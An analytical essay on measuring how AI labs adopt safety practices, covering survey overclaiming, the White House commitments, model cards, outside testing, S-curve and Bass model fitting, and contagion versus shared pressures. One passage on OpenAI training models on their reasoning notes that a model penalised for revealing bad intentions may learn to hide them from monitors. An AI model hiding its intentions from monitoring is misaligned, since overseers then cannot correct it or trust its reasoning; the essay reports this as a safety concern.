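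Misclassification can also make a technique look less effective than it is, a problem related to the one Wossen and colleagues studied. In a large group with the same adoption and error rates as in the first example, about 90 percent of the recorded adopters would actually be using the technique, but so would about 26 percent of the recorded non-adopters. If the errors were unrelated to the results, comparing recorded adopters with recorded non-adopters would show only about 65 percent of the technique's true effect.

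### Overclaiming, secrecy and honest mistakes

A lab should be less likely than a farmer to forget what it did, because it has written records and many people who can consult them. But it has more to gain from a favourable answer. The Future of Life Institute uses companies' answers as evidence for its public grades, and regulators, customers and courts may read them too. Much like the trained farmers in Mozambique, the companies most involved in AI safety also know best what a good answer looks like.

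The institute sent out 35 questions in April 2026, and five of the nine companies answered. One question was about how far each company had implemented its safety framework. Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented", Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI said that implementation was in progress. Z.ai had no published framework. Google DeepMind may not be as far ahead as its answer suggests, because it explained that it had implemented everything required by its policy and by the risks it had detected. OpenAI may have done less than the others, or it may have defined "implemented" more strictly.

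A lab's answer can also be true but misleading. Meta reported that its whistleblowing policy covers safety concerns and pressure to suppress them. The institute considered the policy reasonable on paper, but said Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) and suppressing dissent in other ways. Survey questions about the policy alone would not cover such conduct.

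Secrecy leads to the opposite error. A lab may protect its model weights well but say nothing about how, because the details could help a thief. A researcher who treats silence as non-adoption will then give the lowest score to the lab that discloses least. But a lab that has done nothing to protect its weights also has a reason to stay silent.

Labs can also be mistaken about their own practices. OpenAI has urged developers to be careful about training models on their written reasoning, because a model penalised for revealing bad intentions may learn to hide them. It told the institute that it had disclosed in May 2026 that some of its released models had accidentally received a limited amount of this training. OpenAI corrected the fault and said it had found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. Before OpenAI discovered the mistake, its staff could have sincerely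 reported a practice that the company was not fully following.

The group of companies that answers the survey also changes. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of the eight companies covered by the winter 2025 edition took part. Five also took part in summer 2026, but xAI had dropped out and Meta had joined. A change in the answers between editions may therefore reflect a change in who answered.

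Clerical errors matter more in such a small group. One question was whether the company had released exactly the version of its latest model that it had tested. In the published table, a reply about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in OpenAI's column as well as in Google DeepMind's. Anyone who counted the answers without reading them would attribute to OpenAI an answer that seems to be Google DeepMind's.

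### One name for different practices

A lab that accurately says it has adopted a practice may still reveal little about what it is doing. *Made to Fit* (Ansari, Fiss and Zajac, 2010) proposed two measures of how organisations alter a practice when they adopt it. Fidelity is how closely the new version resembles the previous one in kind. Extensiveness is how much of the practice the organisation puts in place.

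Their main example is total quality management, a way of running a company based on customer focus, continuous improvement and teamwork. A company that follows all three principles in one small department has high fidelity but low extensiveness. If managers introduce a programme of the same name throughout a company but use it mainly to win internal power struggles, extensiveness is high and fidelity is low. Both companies would count as adopters in a survey whose only question was whether they used total quality management.

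The same distinction applies to outside testing of AI models. In the fullest form of outside testing, independent experts test every major model for all the main dangers before release and can publish what they find. The table uses the researchers' terms for the four combinations, with invented examples of outside testing.

| | Low extensiveness | High extensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| High fidelity | "Low-dosage": independent experts test one model for one danger and publish the results | "Full and true": they test every major model for all the main dangers and publish the results |
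| Low fidelity | "Distant": a contractor briefly tries the public version of one model | "Tailored": a contractor tests every major model for all the main dangers but reports only to the lab |

Ansari and colleagues compare each version with the one before it, so they can miss small changes that add up. If each lab copies the previous lab's testing programme with one minor alteration, every copy will look faithful, but the last programme may have little in common with the first.

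They prefer the word "fidelity" to "accuracy" because it does not imply that the original was better. Motorola invented Six Sigma, a method for reducing defects, but General Electric used it much more successfully, partly because it already had compatible systems. A lab that alters a competitor's safety technique may also be improving it, so a researcher has to record what changed before judging whether the change was good or bad.

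Four of the five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute said that they had commissioned outside tests of their latest model before release. Their arrangements differed considerably:

- **Testers:** OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and several private organisations. One of these, the nonprofit METR, had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to test it directly, because it was short of capacity and already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. Anthropic named the UK AI Security Institute's work on cyberattacks and referred the institute to its published reports for the rest. Meta's list included the consultancy Deloitte.
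- **Independence:** The question was about testers with no financial or governance ties to the company. OpenAI listed only METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties. Google DeepMind said that it pays its testers, but that the payment does not depend on what they conclude.
- **Access:** Google DeepMind gave testers a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro without the filters relevant to their field. At least one other company went further and provided a model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

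The timing of outside tests also varied among three companies in the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 survey. One said it had finished the tests before staff throughout the company began using the model, one said it had finished them afterwards, and one said it had finished only those for certain risks by then. All three could truthfully say that outsiders had tested the model before its public release. But if the danger is that a model might sabotage research inside the company, testing it after months of internal use is much less valuable.

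### The White House commitments

The most detailed attempt to check companies' promises against their records examines eight voluntary commitments made to the White House. Seven companies signed them in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights and reward people who report flaws.

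Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For evidence, they used documents the companies had published by the end of 2024 and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analyses. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

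OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. The average was 53 percent. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. A company scored a point if the researchers found a public document showing that it had kept that part of its promise, and zero if they did not. But apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish this information. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have kept a promise without any public evidence of it. They still thought it fair to judge companies by what they disclosed, because the commitments were public and high-profile and the companies had said they supported transparency. That is a reasonable standard for public accountability, but a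 zero doesn't show that a company broke its promise.

The problem is clearest for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Some of them do little model development, and others may have kept their security methods confidential. The abstract gives an average of 17 percent for this commitment, while the results section gives 22.9 percent. Only the lower figure fits the other details, because five companies scored above zero and none met more than two of the three indicators, so the average can't exceed about 21 percent.

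Some of the scores were also generous. Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for watermarking and related methods, although those promises did not apply to them. This raised the average to 92 percent, from 84 percent among the eight companies that did make such models. Meta received the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although its encrypted messaging prevents it from detecting some sexual exploitation. The researchers had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them.

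The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership may not be what made them keep their promises, because Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024, ten months after signing the commitments, and some of the conduct that earned them points may have come before they joined. This is Rogers's problem of "yesterday's innovativeness" again. Membership was also the main way to earn one of the 30 points, the one for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, but that point explains very little of the gap.

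Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with an earlier *MIT Technology Review* article, for which six of the first seven signatories told a journalist how they had addressed their commitments. This is some reassurance that the scoring was sensible. But both investigations relied mainly on what companies chose to say, so they could easily share the same errors.

### Better records

A researcher can avoid relying on memory by using documents written at the time. Many labs publish a system card or model card with each new model, describing the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Because the date and the model are clear, a card is much better evidence of when a practice was in use than an interview two years later. If a practice appears in one card but not the next, the researcher has reason to ask whether the lab has given it up.

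But labs write their own model cards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that they have the final say over what their cards report about outside tests. Google DeepMind also said that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, and that the summary in the model card did not mention these changes. In this case the survey revealed something the card had left out, so the two sources are more useful together than either is alone.

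Archived copies of policies are useful because companies revise their policies and may remove the old versions. Wang and colleagues found that companies often withdraw documents from their websites or move them several layers deep into the site. With dated copies, a researcher can compare the wording before and after a change instead of relying on the company's description of it. For instance, Williams and Freund's finding that Anthropic's pause commitment had always contained exceptions depends on the earlier versions.

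An archive shows when a policy became public, which may not be when the lab adopted it. Anthropic told the institute that it had released a new version of one whistleblowing policy to staff in February 2026 and had also posted it online. Someone with only the public copy might date the change too late. A policy may also take effect long before the lab hires people to carry it out, so a careful study would record separate dates for announcement, internal approval and first use.

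The best evidence would come from outsiders who can see what happens inside a lab. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had shown the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards and some unpublished information, such as the design of its monitoring system. METR regularly conducts a longer assessment of OpenAI, which covers the risks of losing control of AI and of using it to do AI research.

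Outside testers cannot publish everything they learn. OpenAI says they are free to publish tests they run independently on a released model. But a confidentiality agreement covers the results of pre-release tests, so testers need the company's approval to publish those results, which it may redact. Some testers, including government ones, prefer to keep their full findings private.

Evaluators with enough access could settle questions that a survey cannot, such as whether a monitoring system is running and whether anyone responds to its warnings. They could also check dates against internal records, as the tetracycline researchers did with prescriptions. But they can vouch only for what they have examined, so if they don't mention a practice they never assessed, that is very little evidence about whether the lab adopted it.

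Redactions are a smaller problem if the evaluator can say whether they matter. After evaluating an earlier OpenAI model, METR said that OpenAI's review of its report had not changed the report's conclusions or tone. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but METR has less reason than OpenAI to make OpenAI look good. A delay while the lab reviews a report could matter more to a diffusion researcher, who may put the labs' adoptions in the wrong order if the report appears months late and doesn't give the original dates.

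A lab that will not answer a survey is unlikely to let evaluators inside, so outsiders may learn the most from inside access at the labs that were already the most open.

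## Can an S-curve be fitted to a handful of labs?

To learn how many labs will eventually adopt a safety technique and how much they influence one another, a diffusion researcher would normally plot the labs' adoption dates as a cumulative curve and fit an equation to it. The nine labs in the AI Safety Index would provide too little information for that, even if outside evaluators got into all of them and established exactly when each one had adopted the technique.

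### The logistic curve

The simplest equation for an S-curve is the logistic:

N = K / [1 + exp(−a − bt)]

N is the number of adopters at time t, K is the ceiling, b sets how steeply the curve rises, and a shifts it earlier or later. The rate of new adoption is proportional to N × (K − N), the adopters so far multiplied by those still to come, so adoption is fastest when half of the eventual adopters have adopted.

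The economist Zvi Griliches made the logistic a standard tool by fitting it to the spread of hybrid corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, his doctoral dissertation, used the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in 31 states. He worked with a rearranged form of the equation:

ln[N / (K − N)] = a + bt

If the ceiling is right and the growth is logistic, plotting the left-hand side against time gives a straight line, and a simple regression estimates a and b. Griliches chose each ceiling by eye, plotting the figures on special graph paper and trying different ceilings until the points looked like a straight line.

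The fits were excellent. In Louisiana, the straight line explained 99 percent of the variation in the transformed figures (r² = 0.99), with a ceiling of 53 percent of the acreage. In Iowa, the ceiling was 100 percent. Griliches attributed such differences partly to how profitable the seed was in each place.

In *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, Dixon (1980) repeated Griliches's analysis with more recent data. According to Meyers and Rhode, in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, hybrid seed spread past Griliches's ceilings in the late 1950s and 1960s and eventually covered nearly 100 percent of the acreage almost everywhere. Sutch puts the national figure at 96.3 percent by 1960. Griliches's curves had fit the early data almost perfectly but underestimated how far adoption would go.

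Griliches may still have been right about the seed on sale at the time. Meyers and Rhode report that hybrid seed cost about 3.5 times as much as ordinary seed in the late 1930s but only 1.8 times as much by the mid-1950s, and breeders kept improving it. Cheaper and better seed could have raised the ceiling. Griliches also claimed only that the curve was a "summary device" a little more sophisticated than an average. The logistic served that purpose well, since it reduced a large table of figures to three numbers per state, but forecasting from it was much riskier.

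### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a model that gives a reason for the curve's shape. In each period, someone who will eventually adopt but has not yet done so has this chance of adopting:

p + qF

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the chance of adopting regardless of what anyone else has done. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much that chance grows as others adopt. The model also needs a ceiling, m, which is the number who will ever adopt. If N have adopted so far, the expected number of new adopters in the next period is:

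(p + qN/m) × (m − N)

*The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives the example of a room temperature control with p = 0.1, q = 0.41 and a ceiling of 16 million buyers. In the first period, a tenth of the potential buyers, or 1.6 million, buy one. In the second, F is 0.1, so each remaining buyer's chance of buying rises to 0.141 and about 2.03 million more buy. Sales peak at about 2.5 million in the fourth period and then fall, because the growing chance of buying applies to fewer and fewer people.

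If q is larger than p, new adoptions rise to a peak before they decline. If q is smaller, they are highest at the start, as with ticket sales for a blockbuster film. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic.

In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, Bass (1969) tested the model on eleven consumer durables and reported good predictions of when sales would peak and how high. Marketers have since used the model widely, often to forecast a new product's sales from its first few years. A researcher with a few years of data on AI labs would be attempting much the same thing.

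### What goes wrong when the data stop early

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, investigated odd patterns in such forecasts. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed, which would mean that the spread was about to stop just as the data ended. The estimate of imitation also tended to fall as later data were added.

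They first fitted the Bass model to twelve real innovations, adding later observations one step at a time. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose 10 percent, the estimated ceiling rose about 5 percent, the estimate of q fell about 10 percent and that of p rose about 15 percent. The estimates were supposed to describe fixed properties of an innovation, but they changed depending on when the researcher stopped collecting data.

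The estimates might have drifted because the Bass model was wrong for these innovations. To check this, Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated data from the model itself, so they knew that the model was correct and what the true values were. The estimates still drifted by about the same amounts. Under conditions typical of marketing studies, the usual method could underestimate the ceiling and p by 20 percent and overestimate q by 30 percent.

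The errors were larger when the data were noisier, when there were fewer observations, and when the observations stopped further below the true ceiling. In each case, the data contain too little information to determine three unknowns separately. A low ceiling with strong imitation and a high ceiling with weak imitation can produce nearly the same early curve, so which one fits best depends on small random variations in the data.

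If nine labs would eventually adopt a technique, a 20 percent underestimate would put the ceiling at 7.2. The researcher might then report two labs as permanent holdouts, and a true q of 0.40 could appear as 0.52. A critic might use the first result to accuse two labs of obstinacy, and a promoter might use the second to argue that publicising early adopters would bring in the rest, though both conclusions could come entirely from stopping the study too soon.

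An S-curve can be misleading if the data end too early, as with the CAT scanner, a machine that combines X-rays into cross-sectional images. According to Rogers, the United States had 6 scanners in 1973, and 45, 202, 475, 901 and 1,042 in the following five years. It added 141 in 1978, down from 426 the year before. With Griliches's method, a ceiling of about 1,100 makes these six points lie close to a straight line, with an r² above 0.99. But growth picked up again, and by 1980 there were 1,471 scanners, a third more than that ceiling.

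The direction of the error varies, so a single standard correction would not work. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the direction depends on the curve's skew. When the data were skewed further to the left than the Bass model allows, the estimates drifted as Van den Bulte and Lilien had described. When the data were skewed further to the right, with a longer tail of late adopters, the drift reversed, so early data made imitation look too weak. Researchers cannot see how long the tail is until the late adopters have adopted.

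A more flexible equation does not solve the problem either. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added parameters to the model for six innovations, the estimates drifted more. Bemmaor and Lee's more flexible model forecast real data better than the Bass model one period ahead, but its accuracy fell faster at two or three periods ahead.

The published margins of error may be too narrow. *On the Econometrics of the Bass Diffusion Model* (Boswijk and Franses, 2005) showed that two common ways of fitting the model seriously overstate how precise the estimates are.

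### Four half-years of invented data

Suppose one lab adopts a technique in the first half-year, and the total rises to two, four and then six labs over the next three half-years. The table shows the results of fitting a logistic curve to these totals by Griliches's method, using four different ceilings.

| Assumed ceiling | Fitted totals (actual: 1, 2, 4, 6) | r² | Forecast for fifth half-year | Forecast for sixth half-year |
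|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.9, 2.2, 4.3, 5.9 | 0.986 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| 9 | 1.0, 2.1, 3.9, 6.0 | 0.998 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| 12 | 1.0, 2.0, 3.8, 6.1 | 0.997 | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| 30 | 1.0, 2.0, 3.6, 6.4 | 0.991 | 10.4 | 15.2 |

All four curves come within half a lab of every observation, but their predicted totals for a year later are about 7, 8, 10 and 15 labs. Waiting another half-year would help only a little, since a total of eight labs by then would fit a ceiling of either 9 or 12.

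A researcher studying nine labs can rule out ceilings of 12 and 30, but only because the size of the group is known in advance. The four observations do not rule them out, and they cannot show whether the ceiling is seven or nine, that is, whether two labs will never adopt. That may be the most important question for anyone worried about safety.

The Bass model is even more fragile here. Lilien and colleagues give four observations as the minimum for fitting it, so these data just qualify. A least-squares fit, starting from zero adopters, puts the ceiling at 9.6 and q at 0.66. If one of the labs that adopted in the fourth half-year had taken a few weeks longer and missed the cut-off, the last total would have been five, and the same method would give a ceiling of 5.2 and a q of 0.94. If one more lab had adopted just in time, making the total seven, the best-fitting curve would bend upwards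 and have no ceiling. The timing of one lab's adoption could therefore change whether the technique appeared to be nearly finished spreading or only just starting.

Lilien and colleagues recommend estimating only p and q from the adoption data and taking the ceiling from another source, such as a survey of what people intend to buy. This would make the calculation more stable, but a lab's stated intentions may be no more reliable than its account of what it has already done. Setting the ceiling at nine would assume that every lab will eventually adopt, which would build pro-innovation bias into the equation.

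A researcher could also borrow p and q from a similar innovation that has already spread. Lilien and colleagues warn that the available examples are mostly successes, because little is known about the sales patterns of products that failed. Forecasts based on these examples will tend to be too favourable.

### Categories with less than one lab in them

For nine labs, Rogers's adopter categories would have these sizes:

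| Category | Share of adopters | Number out of nine labs |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | 0.2 |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | 1.2 |
| Early majority | 34% | 3.1 |
| Late majority | 34% | 3.1 |
| Laggards | 16% | 1.4 |

A researcher could round these to whole labs, but the rounding would then determine whether the first lab to adopt counts as an innovator or an early adopter. Rogers describes innovators as venturesome people with contacts outside their own community, and early adopters as locally respected people whom others ask for advice. He based these descriptions on studies of many people, and presented them as simplified types with no sharp breaks between them. A researcher cannot use them to describe the character of a lab that happened to publish a policy three weeks before its competitor.

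The categories also assume that everybody has adopted. If three of the nine labs have not, they have no adoption date and so no category. A researcher could classify only the six adopters in the invented example, using the mean and standard deviation of their adoption dates. The two labs that adopted in the fourth half-year would be laggards if the researcher divides by six when calculating the standard deviation, but late majority if the researcher divides by five, as statisticians usually do for a sample. It would be odd to call them laggards anyway, since three labs still have not adopted.

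Rogers's remedy for incomplete adoption was to combine many innovations into one score for each adopter. A researcher could similarly rank the labs by how early they adopted a range of safety measures. This would use more information, but the researcher would still have only nine labs to sort into five categories.

Rogers conceded that "laggard" was a bad name, though he thought any replacement would soon sound just as insulting. Farmers given the label in a study of 259 at least stay anonymous, but everyone knows which companies it refers to in a study of nine labs.

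His account of when an innovation takes off has the same problem. He placed the critical stage between about 10 percent adoption and 20 or 25 percent, after which he thought it was probably impossible to stop an innovation from spreading further. Among nine labs, the second or third adopter would take the group past that point, but the other six or seven could probably still refuse.

### Why the shape proves so little

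The bell curve of new adoptions and the S-curve of total adoptions are two ways of plotting the same dates. If adoptions become more frequent up to some point and then less frequent, their running total always forms an S, so an S-curve shows only that the dates cluster around a single peak. For instance, if one, one, two, three, one and one labs adopt in successive half-years, the totals are 1, 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9.

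Contagion can produce such a peak, but so can a legal deadline that each lab prepares for independently. In *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, Metcalfe warns against inferring the process from the shape of the curve, even for much larger groups. A logistic process may not produce a logistic curve, because the ceiling and speed of adoption may change as suppliers improve the innovation or as its older rivals improve.

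The total in an S-curve also never falls, because it counts everyone who has ever adopted. A lab that used a technique for six months and then dropped it stays in the total. A plot of the labs currently using the technique would show the drop, but it might rise and fall several times, in which case neither the logistic nor the basic Bass model would describe it.

### Who counts as a potential adopter

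Before calculating any percentage, a researcher has to decide which companies count as potential adopters. If six companies use a technique, that is 67 percent of the nine in the AI Safety Index, 38 percent of a group of sixteen (the number that signed the White House commitments), and 20 percent of a group of thirty developers. The choice also affects which adopter category a company falls into. By Rogers's percentages, the seventh company to adopt belongs to the late majority in a group of nine and to the early majority in a group of thirty.

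The size of the group can also change between observations. The Future of Life Institute covered eight companies in its winter 2025 edition and nine in summer 2026. If five of the eight had adopted a measure and the ninth had not, the adoption rate would fall from 63 to 56 percent even though no company had changed its practice. A lab can also drop out of the group if its models fall behind.

Griliches faced a version of this problem with farmers in the South, who adopted hybrid corn much later than farmers in Iowa, but had no satisfactory hybrids for southern conditions until the mid-1940s. He argued that it made no sense to blame them for being slow without taking this into account, and he treated the date when suitable seed arrived separately from the speed of adoption afterwards. Similarly, an AI company that released its first model in 2025 was not a potential adopter of pre-release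 testing in 2023. A developer that only releases model weights may never be a potential adopter of a filter that runs on the developer's servers.

An S-curve of labs also counts each lab equally. If three of nine labs adopt a safeguard, the adoption rate is 33 percent, even if those three handle 90 percent of all conversations with AI models. For a safeguard against everyday misuse, the share of conversations protected would be more informative. If a danger arises only in the most capable models, adoption by the one or two leading labs is what matters, and their share of users may be irrelevant.

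Adoption is also often partial within a company. Metcalfe describes the economist Edwin Mansfield's research on American railways' switch from steam engines to diesel. Of thirty randomly chosen railways, more than 70 percent took over eight years to complete the switch, and 10 percent took more than fourteen. Counting the railways that had bought a diesel engine would have overstated for years how many trains diesels pulled. Likewise, if six of nine equally sized labs monitor their models' reasoning, but each does so for only half of its traffic, the method covers a third of all traffic.

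### Curves for larger groups

S-curves can still be useful. In *Diffusion of New Products* (1995), Bass described his model as an empirical generalisation because the same pattern had recurred for many products and services in many countries. Mansfield also got useful results from studying large firms, which are closer to AI labs than households are. He fitted logistic curves to twelve innovations in four industries and then asked why some had spread faster than others. Metcalfe reports that the profitability and cost of the innovations accounted for about nine-tenths of the differences in speed. Mansfield could learn this only by comparing the curves of several innovations.

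A researcher might therefore fit a curve to all developers that release AI models, of which there are far more than nine, or to all the models people can use. Either approach could show, for example, whether watermarking is spreading faster than outside testing.

A researcher studying developers would need a list of all those that could have adopted the measure, including small companies and those that refused. For each developer, the list would need the dates it entered the field, first used the measure and, if it did, stopped, with "use" defined the same way throughout. The observations should continue well past the peak in new adoptions, because estimates of the ceiling are much less reliable before then. The researcher would also have to allow for growth in the number of developers. Van den Bulte and Lilien point out that ignoring such growth can itself make the estimated ceiling rise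 and the estimate of imitation fall.

For deployed models, the study would need a list of versions with their release and withdrawal dates, a record of which safeguards were switched on, and a measure of how much people used each version. Open-weight models would be the hardest to cover, because nobody has a complete list of the modified copies.

Counting models instead of companies can also make a sample look larger than it is. If nine labs offer 500 versions and each lab has one policy for all its products, the researcher has 500 rows of data but only nine decisions. When a lab with 100 versions introduces a watermark, adoption jumps by 20 percentage points in a day. The curve could accurately describe how much of the market has the safeguard, but its steepest part might reflect one company's decision, and a researcher who estimated q from it would mistake that company's size for imitation.

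## Did the labs influence one another, or react to the same pressures?

Labs that adopt a safety measure at about the same time may be copying one another, or they may all be responding to the same law or public event. If they are copying, persuading one lab to adopt the measure may bring in others, and one lab's withdrawal may also spread. If they are all obeying a law, persuading one lab changes only that lab, and repealing the law could undo every adoption at once.

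Diffusion researchers have argued over a similar question for decades, mostly about the doctors in a Columbia University study that traced tetracycline prescriptions through pharmacies.

### The tetracycline dispute

In *Medical Innovation* (1966), James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel followed 125 general practitioners in four small Illinois cities for about a year and a half after a new drug's launch in November 1953. Interviewers asked the doctors to name up to three colleagues with whom they discussed medical practice and up to three whose advice they sought. The study concluded that contagion among doctors had helped to spread the drug, and it became a standard example of contagion. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, also found contagion in the data, but argued that doctors were copying colleagues who held a similar position in the local network, and so were potential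 rivals, rather than the colleagues they talked to.

In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) pointed out that these analyses had left out the manufacturers. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, about two a week. It also advertised heavily in medical journals and sent representatives to doctors' offices. "We swamped them with Achromycin," one representative recalled, using Lederle's brand name. Doctors also had little need for a colleague's opinion, because tetracycline resembled antibiotics they already prescribed, had fewer side effects and cost no more, and they could quickly see whether it was working.

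To test whether marketing could explain the results, Van den Bulte and Lilien modelled the chance that a doctor who had not yet adopted would do so in a given month:

chance of adopting = F(doctor's characteristics + season + advertising + b × share of relevant colleagues who had already adopted)

F turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1, and b measures contagion. The characteristics included a doctor's age and the number of journals he or she received. For advertising, they counted the pages Lederle and its competitors had bought in three medical magazines, and assumed that each page's effect faded by a quarter every month.

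The table compares doctors whose relevant colleagues had all adopted with doctors whose relevant colleagues had not adopted at all. A ratio of 1 means no contagion.

| Relevant colleagues | Odds ratio, advertising left out | Odds ratio, advertising included |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion partners and advisers | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| The same, by Burt's measure | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Doctors in a similar network position | 2.7 | 0.6 |
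| The same, by Burt's measure | 2.2 | 1.0 |

When the model left out advertising, all four measures showed contagion, although the evidence for the first was weak. When the model included it, none of the four ratios differed significantly from 1. The sociologist Max Weber had described people in a street who all put up their umbrellas when a shower begins, each reacting to the rain and not to the other people. On Van den Bulte and Lilien's account, the doctors were likewise reacting to Lederle's marketing.

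Their result does not quite establish this. The advertising figures vary by month but not by doctor, and Lederle's advertising built up in step with the number of adopters. Controlling for anything else that grew over the same period, such as favourable coverage in the medical press, might also have made the contagion effect disappear. The estimates are also imprecise, and a ratio of 1.7 would be a substantial effect if real.

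Van den Bulte and Lilien concede that their model does not separate hearing about a drug from deciding to use it. The doctors' accounts suggest that the distinction matters. Asked what had originally influenced them, 57 percent credited company representatives and 7 percent colleagues. But colleagues were the most common final source of information before adoption, at 28 percent, compared with 5 percent for representatives. Salesmen and neighbours had played similar roles in the spread of hybrid corn.

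A later reanalysis of the same data found that a doctor's network did affect adoption, and called the earlier finding about marketing misleading. It used a multilevel model that let the baseline chance of adoption vary by city and month, to account for influences shared by doctors in the same place and month. With only about 120 doctors in the data, the result seems to depend on how the model treats the rise in adoption they all shared. The tetracycline data are therefore no longer safe evidence of contagion, but they also don't clearly show that marketing alone drove adoption.

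*Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011) provides better evidence of contagion, from a different drug. The researchers studied a new treatment for a chronic and sometimes fatal viral infection in San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York. They knew how many sales calls each doctor had received each month. They also used a separate baseline for each month, so that an event affecting all the doctors at once would not be mistaken for contagion. Of the 185 doctors, 65 adopted the drug within 17 months.

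Doctors were more likely to adopt the drug if the colleagues they consulted or referred patients to were prescribing a lot of it. Adoption alone by those colleagues made no detectable difference. The effect was clear only among doctors who did not rate themselves highly as opinion leaders.

Christophe Van den Bulte worked on both studies, and their findings are compatible. Doctors could not quickly see whether the newer drug was working, and an editorial in a leading journal had urged caution, so a colleague's experience was more valuable than it had been with tetracycline. It is also hard to see quickly whether many AI safety techniques are working, which makes influence among labs plausible. If labs behave like these doctors, a competitor's heavy use of a technique should persuade them more than the competitor's announcement of it. But Iyengar and colleagues studied one product in three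 cities, and doctors do not compete with one another as AI companies do.

### How S-curves arise without contagion

Adopters who ignore one another can still produce an S-curve if they differ in how much they are willing to pay for the innovation. For example, say the yearly cost of a monitoring system falls by $1 million every six months, from $8 million to $4 million. One lab is willing to pay $8 million, two will pay $7 million, three $6 million, two $5 million and one $4 million. If each lab buys the system as soon as the cost falls to what it is willing to pay, the total number of adopters follows an S-curve, rising from 1 to 3, 6, 8 and then 9. Van den Bulte and Lilien describe the general case, in which a steadily falling price and a bell-shaped spread of willingness to pay produce an S-curve.

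Growing outside pressure can also make adoptions speed up and then slow down, even if the labs are all alike. As public concern about a danger rises, each lab that hasn't yet adopted becomes more likely to do so. Adoptions eventually slow down because few labs are left.

Contagion can also occur without an obvious S-curve. In Iyengar and colleagues' study, the spread of the antiviral drug had no pronounced S-shape, partly because the company made fewer sales calls to the remaining doctors over time.

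### Why similarity looks like influence

Adoption dates combined with records of who is in contact with whom are more informative than an adoption curve, because a researcher can check whether members tend to adopt after their contacts have. But people usually choose friends who resemble them, which sociologists call homophily, and similar people often do similar things without influencing one another. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that observation alone generally cannot separate influence from homophily.

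"Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies" gives the example of Joey, who jumps off a bridge, and his friend Ian, who jumps later. Joey may have inspired Ian. Or they may have become friends because both love thrills, and Ian would have jumped anyway. Or the bridge may be collapsing, which gives both of them a good reason to jump.

If the cause is a shared love of thrills, Joey's jump still predicts Ian's, because it makes it more likely that Joey is a thrill-seeker and that his friend Ian is one too. A researcher who could measure the love of thrills could control for it. Otherwise, a larger sample will not help, because influence and a shared love of thrills predict the same data. Shalizi and Thomas also examined a popular test that uses one-sided friendships. The test assumes that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian,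 influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian. In their simulation, this kind of asymmetry appeared even though nobody influenced anyone.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so people at the two companies may well have had similar ideas about the dangers of AI. If one company adopts a safety measure soon after the other, it may be following the other's example or acting on a view that both already held.

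Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and attribute copied behaviour to a shared trait. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which each person had a fixed trait and made a first choice by tossing a coin. People then repeatedly copied their neighbours, who tended to share their trait. The trait soon predicted people's choices, although it had no effect on them, and the direction of the link could reverse within a single run. In the same way, closely connected labs might copy a practice from one another, and a researcher might then credit it to their safety culture.

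Shalizi's *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks* lists later work on partial remedies, including a method that infers hidden traits from people's positions in the network. The method is unlikely to be much use with nine labs.

### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are a good test case because companies publish them, which makes their dates unusually clear. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions from all twelve companies known to have a framework for catastrophic risks.

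| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its own |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks; four more join later |
| 17 June and 2 July 2024 | Naver and Magic publish |
| 3–17 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (in draft), Cohere and NVIDIA publish |
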